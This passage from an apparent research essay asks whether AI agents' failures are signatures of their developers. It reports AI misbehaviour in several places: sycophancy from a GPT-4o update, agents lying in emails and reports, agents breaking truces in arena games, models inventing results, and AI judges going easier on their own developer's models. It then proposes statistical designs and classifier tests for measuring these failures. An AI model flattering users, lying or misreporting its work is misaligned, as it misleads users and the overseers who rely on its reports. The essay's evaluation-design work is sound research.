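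The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.2. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the main grader is unchanged and still has most of the weight.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

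Withdrawing the update removed the excessive sycophancy but probably not the whole tendency. In Anthropic's tests that summer, GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic, as were most of the other models. The episode therefore involved a brief failure specific to one update and a milder one that many models shared.

It also shows that one version name can cover more than one model. Users saw the name "GPT-4o" before, during and after the update, so a researcher who tested it on 26 April and again in May could have found a large change in character under the same name. Studies that compare versions need to record the date or exact release as well as the name.

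Removing Opus 4.7's business training was also a targeted fix, but the failure came from training on one kind of work. Such training can have surprisingly wide effects. Pillay cites research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it praise Nazis and talk of enslaving humans. One explanation is that the model learned what sort of character would write such code. If training in hard bargaining similarly teaches a model to act like a ruthless trader, it may also act that way when handling refunds and dealing with rivals, and fixing its behavior in one of these areas would not remove the underlying character.

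### Learning from a rival's model

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. A developer might collect the stronger model's answers to a million questions and train its own model to give similar ones. The new model can pick up the stronger model's habits along with its abilities. If this is common, a failure typical of Claude could appear in a model from a company unrelated to Anthropic.

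Several Chinese models have trained at least partly on Claude's outputs, according to Pillay. When Moonshot released Kimi 2.5, some users who asked the model what it was got the answer "I am Claude". This is only weak evidence that Kimi behaves like Claude in other ways. A model could learn that sentence from copies of Claude's conversations on the public web, and a developer could train a model to stop giving that answer without removing deeper similarities.

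The extent of distillation is often disputed. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Even if he is right, Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models.

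Kimi K3 resembles some Claude models in how it works. In Zhao and colleagues' scores, it was close to Claude Opus 4.8 in how often it stated a plan and how flatly it narrated its own checks. Distillation could explain this, but newer models from many developers have moved in the same direction, and two GPT models were equally restrained. In July's arena games, a Kimi model broke one truce while Opus 5 broke eleven, so if Kimi did learn from Claude, it doesn't seem to have picked up the tendency to break truces.

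Distillation between developers would probably spread visible habits more than hidden ones. The transfer of hidden habits that Cloud and colleagues found depends on the two models sharing a starting point, and rival developers' models normally don't. A student model from another company could still pick up a habit of lecturing or announcing every step, because these are visible in the text it trains on. It could also learn to invent results if the teacher's examples contained invented results and nobody filtered them out.

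Developers are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards against it that earlier Opus models did not have in the same form. If such measures work, model families may become easier to tell apart. Existing models from two developers can resemble each other because of copying, similar public data or similar ideas of what a good assistant is, and it is often impossible to tell which from their behavior alone.

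## How to test whether a signature belongs to the developer

Most of the long experiments compared one model from each developer, so they can't separate a developer's signature from a model's. A better test would include several model versions from each developer and enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. The losses in MMM-Bench, where three models each started five businesses, could help estimate how many runs are needed.

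### Fifteen losses

These are the losses that Andon Labs lists, sorted by size:

| Model | Loss of each business | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $202.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89.40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256.40 |

An analysis of variance compares the differences between the models' averages with the differences between businesses run by the same model:

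1. The average loss over all 15 businesses is $182.80. The three models' averages differ from it by $19.80, $93.40 and $73.60. The squares of these differences add up to 14,533, and multiplying by the five businesses per model gives 72,663. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, gives 36,331.
2. The squared differences between each business and its own model's average add up to 174,816. Dividing by 12, the number of businesses minus the number of models, gives 14,568.
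3. The ratio of the two results, called F, is 36,331 / 14,568 = 2.49.

If the models were equally good at avoiding losses, an F of 2.49 or more would occur about 12% of the time, so the losses alone don't establish that the models differ.

The ICC comes from the same figures. Averages of five businesses would differ somewhat by chance even if the models were identical, so we first subtract the variation expected from chance. The variance between models is then (36,331 − 14,568) / 5 = 4,353, and the ICC is 4,353 / (4,353 + 14,568) = 0.23, which means about a quarter of the variation is between models.

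The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier for Epstein's averages, also gives the reliability of an average over several businesses, with the ICC in place of r. With five businesses per model, the reliability is 5 × 0.23 / (1 + 4 × 0.23) = 0.60. To reach 0.8, a common target, each model would have to run 14 businesses (13.4, rounded up). That number is uncertain because 15 businesses are too few to estimate the ICC well, and the ICC's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.95. If the true ICC were 0.05, each model would need 76 businesses, and if it were 0.5, four would be enough.

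One business strongly affects the result. Claude's shop for same-day funeral programs lost $503 and accounts for just over half of the variation within models. A rank test (Kruskal-Wallis), which uses only the order of the losses, gives a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.12. Leaving that shop out of the analysis of variance lowers the p-value to 0.01. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the losses could therefore report either a significant difference or none.

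Profit is also a poor measure of how these models behave. According to Faisal, the funeral program shop brought in $338, the most of any business, but also lost the most money. Claude's permit-report business and a Gemini business called Pine & Crew had similar losses, $134 and $130, although Claude's made four sales and Pine & Crew made none.

Whether a business sold anything is a simple measure of conduct, and it separates the models somewhat better than losses do. Claude ran four of the five businesses that made a sale. If the model made no difference, one model would have at least four of the five about 5% of the time, compared with 12% for the difference in losses. Counts of false statements or requests for human help might separate the models even better, because they depend less on whether an advertisement happens to reach a buyer.

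### Several versions from each developer

However many businesses the three models ran, the result would describe Fable 5.2, Astra and Neon, not their developers. A fuller design has four developers, three versions from each, six tasks, two harnesses and ten runs of every combination, or 1,440 runs in all. Every version does every task in both harnesses. The failure rate in one run is then a sum:

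y = μ + D + V + T + H + DT + VT + DH + VH + e

Here μ is the overall average. D is the effect of the developer, V of the version within its developer, T of the task and H of the harness. The pairs stand for combinations. For example, VT is large if a version fails unusually often on one task compared with its record elsewhere. The last term, e, covers everything that differs between runs under the same conditions. (A complete model would also include combinations of three.)

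The size of each component bears on a different view:

| Component | What a large value would mean | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| D | A developer's versions fail alike and differ from rivals' versions | Developer signature |
| V | Versions from one developer differ from one another across tasks | Version view |
| T, H | All models fail more in some settings than in others | Setting view |
| DT, VT | Failures depend on the task as well as the model | Setting view, or a narrow trait |
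| DH, VH | Failures depend on which harness a model runs in | Setting view |
| e | The same version fails differently from run to run | Chance, or the history of each run |

The trait view predicts that D and V together will be large compared with the combinations. It doesn't predict which will be larger, although that determines whether a buyer can rely on the developer's name. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model has a single term for each AI model, so it can't separate D from V.

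When a failure is a yes-or-no event, such as lying in an email, the sum can describe the logarithm of its odds. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses this approach for emails between trading agents. It adjusts for the tendency of emails from the same simulation, and from the same sender within it, to resemble one another. Without that adjustment, a lie that one agent repeated in 200 emails would count as 200 independent pieces of evidence.

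### Why more runs don't replace more versions

The number of developers limits what the design can show about D. The four averages' differences from the overall average must add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, which leaves only three degrees of freedom. Running every model a thousand times would make the averages more precise, but there would still be only four.

The test for a developer effect also has to compare differences between developers with differences between versions from the same developer. With 12 versions from four developers, that comparison has 12 − 4 = 8 degrees of freedom, and more runs don't increase that number either.

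Suppose the variance between developers and the variance between versions from one developer are both 9, and the variance between runs is 90. The table shows how often each design would detect the developer effect at the 5% significance level, assuming all effects are normally distributed and interactions with task and harness are negligible.

| Versions per developer | Runs of each combination | Total runs | Chance of detection |
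|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,440 | 41% |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 43% |
| 6 | 10 | 2,880 | 70% |
| 6 | 1 | 288 | 55% |

The 288-run design does better than the 1,440-run design because it has twice as many versions. With only three versions per developer, even unlimited runs would hardly help. If the combinations weren't negligible, all the percentages would be lower.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and cautions that its estimates of the variance between them are therefore only indicative. A comparison of four developers has an even smaller sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which shrink with repetition, from the effects of choices such as the scoring method, which don't, so even 10,000 runs won't correct for a biased judge.

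It may also be better to use more tasks and fewer repeats. In a comparison of models in *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between whole reruns accounted for only 0.6% of the variation, far less than the difficulty of individual problems or the fit between model and problem. But about 27% of the variation remained unexplained, and this probably includes chance differences on single problems. Long agent runs also have more opportunities to diverge than reasoning problems do.

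### The closest existing test

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, directly tested whether models differ by developer. The study gave 18 models from six organizations short passages with blanks to fill in. Each blank of interest had five options, which formed a scale from one end of a trait to the other. On 14 scales, one end was a defined failure, such as deferring to authority or being overconfident.

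The developers ranked in a fairly similar order from scale to scale, with an agreement of 0.53, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Of the five developers with complete results, Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest failure score on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta had the highest on 10.

This agreement is less informative about developers than it seems. Five of the scales measure forms of sycophancy, and two measure the same trait in opposite directions, so the 14 results are not independent. More importantly, the same models appear on every scale. If some models are generally better than others, even random groups of three would tend to rank the same on every scale, because a group with a bad model would do badly throughout. Meta's scores depended heavily on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, Meta would have ranked third instead of fifth on two of the scales.

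A simple check is to shuffle the developers' names among the models thousands of times and recalculate the agreement each time. If agreement is much higher with the real grouping than with the shuffled ones, that would be good evidence that developers matter.

The standard deviation between developers' average scores was 0.84 to 2.09 times the standard deviation between models from one developer. With about three models per developer, chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.6, so developers probably differ in how their models answer these questions, though the study didn't test agents.

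Bosnjakovic also warns that the study's p-values are too low, because their calculation assumes that hundreds of answers from the same few models are independent. The newer model had lower failure scores in 26 of 30 comparisons between successive generations from the same developer. A fair test therefore has to match the developers' models on release date. It should also match them on size, since Anthropic's group included a flagship model while Google's consisted mostly of its smaller, faster ones.

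### Naming the developer of a new model

If a developer has a signature, its older models' failures should help identify its next model. Researchers could test this with the same 1,440 runs:

1. Take the two older versions from each developer on five of the six tasks, and count each type of failure in every run.
2. Train a classifier to name the developer from these counts.
3. Give the classifier the failure counts of each developer's newest version on the sixth task, and take its most common answer for each version.
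4. Compare the result with guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for four developers.

The classifier should be given only failure counts. If it were also given the models' text, it could identify the developer by writing style, which is far more consistent than the models' failures. It also shouldn't be able to tell developers apart merely by how often their models fail. One way to prevent this is to replace the raw count of each failure type with its share of all failures in the run.

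The result has to be counted by model version, because the classifier could get half of the 80 runs on the new task right by always recognizing two of the four new models and missing the other two. Random guessing would get at least three of the four versions right about 5% of the time and all four about 0.4% of the time, so three correct answers would be borderline and four would be convincing. Each developer's next release would bring the total to eight predictions, and random guessing would get five or more right only about 3% of the time.

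If the classifier recognized older versions on the sixth task but not the new ones, that would support the view that a signature belongs to the version rather than the developer. If it couldn't recognize even the older versions on that task, their failures would depend mainly on the task.

Nobody seems to have run this test on agents' failures, but related studies suggest how hard it might be. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the distribution of their one-token answers. It assigned each of 163 models to the family of the most similar other model and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This is evidence of family resemblance in single tokens, not in failures. The most similar model could also be from the same generation rather than an earlier one. Such matches may be easier, because *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that different generations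 of Llama were often easier to tell apart than different sizes within one generation.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* identified 24 coding models with 91% to 99% accuracy when it had earlier examples of each. It then tested the method on four models for which it had examples only of their relatives. The method mistook them for a known model only 12% to 15% of the time. New versions evidently don't act just like their relatives, but the study didn't test whether they resemble those relatives more than they resemble rival models. The same data would probably be enough to test that.

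The harness and the release date could both mislead a classifier. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to recognize 14 models by how they clicked and scrolled through websites. Its score reached 96% in the best cases, but fell to near chance when it was trained on one harness and tested on another. Training on both harnesses raised the score to 74–81%. *Agent trajectories as programs* finds that models from similar release periods behave most alike. If a classifier is trained on older models, and one developer's are more recent than the others', it might attribute every new model to that developer.

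### Guarding against biased counts

Researchers should publish their definitions of each failure before the first run. Andon's rule for lies in the vending simulation is a good model because it specifies the evidence needed to call a false price a lie. Huang and colleagues set a cutoff in advance for how often an error must recur on sibling tasks. Researchers should also specify in advance which statistical test they will use and how they will treat extreme results like the $503 loss.

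Judges shouldn't know which model they are scoring. The style of a text can reveal its source even after the models' names are removed, so it would be safer to show judges a plain list of events, such as "told the owner it had ordered 40 cartons" and "the log contains no order". Researchers could then ask the judges to guess the developer. If the guesses beat chance, the list still reveals too much.

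The judges should come from several developers, and none should score its own developer's models. Suppose two models each make false claims in 20% of their reports, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the honest reports from either model. Suppose it also catches 80% of the false reports from a rival developer's model but only 60% of those from its own developer's model. It will flag 20% of all reports from the rival's model and 16% from its own developer's, even though the two models are equally unreliable.

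If people check a sample of reports from each developer, researchers can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarms) / (share caught − false alarms)

For the favored model, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, the correct rate. This check is still necessary with several judges. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, judges from different model families hardly agreed when they classified agents' behavior.

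Researchers also need to control the history each run starts with. Half of the ten runs could start with empty notes, and the other half with a prepared history that is the same for every model. Comparing the two halves would show whether a failure depends on that history, without adding runs.

Finally, researchers should publish every run, including those that crashed or they stopped early. Missing runs can distort a comparison if they are more common for some developers. On two of Bosnjakovic's scales, timeouts left some organizations with only 23% to 41% of the expected answers, while Meta's were nearly complete. Researchers should also publish null results, as Bosnjakovic did by reporting all 18 scales, including three on which developers didn't clearly differ.

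### What it would cost

According to Andon Labs, one simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 1,440 runs of similar length would cost between about $150,000 and $1.17 million. Model fees for agents running real businesses fall within the same per-run range. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on model fees for seven 72-hour runs, or about $400 each, in addition to the money the agents spent.

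The design with 288 runs would cost between $29,952 and $233,280. If only two of the six tasks were long, there would be 96 long runs and 192 short ones, and the total would be roughly $10,000 to $78,000, plus the cost of judging. The estimate for short runs comes from *Agent trajectories as programs*, where short coding tasks cost between $0.02 and $3.42 each with older models.

With one run per combination, this cheaper design can't separate chance from failures that occur only with a particular model version, task and harness together. It also can't compare empty notes with a shared history. Short tasks may miss habits that take weeks to develop, such as the radio stations' catchphrases, so two of the tasks should stay long. Six comparable versions from each developer could also be hard to find, because developers withdraw old models.

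Starting with existing records would cost even less. Zhao and colleagues drew their trajectories from public sources, so other researchers could label the failures in those trajectories and estimate D and V separately. The estimates would be rough because the versions, tasks and harnesses would be unevenly distributed. But if the estimated developer effect were close to zero for a particular failure, researchers could leave that failure out of the expensive runs.
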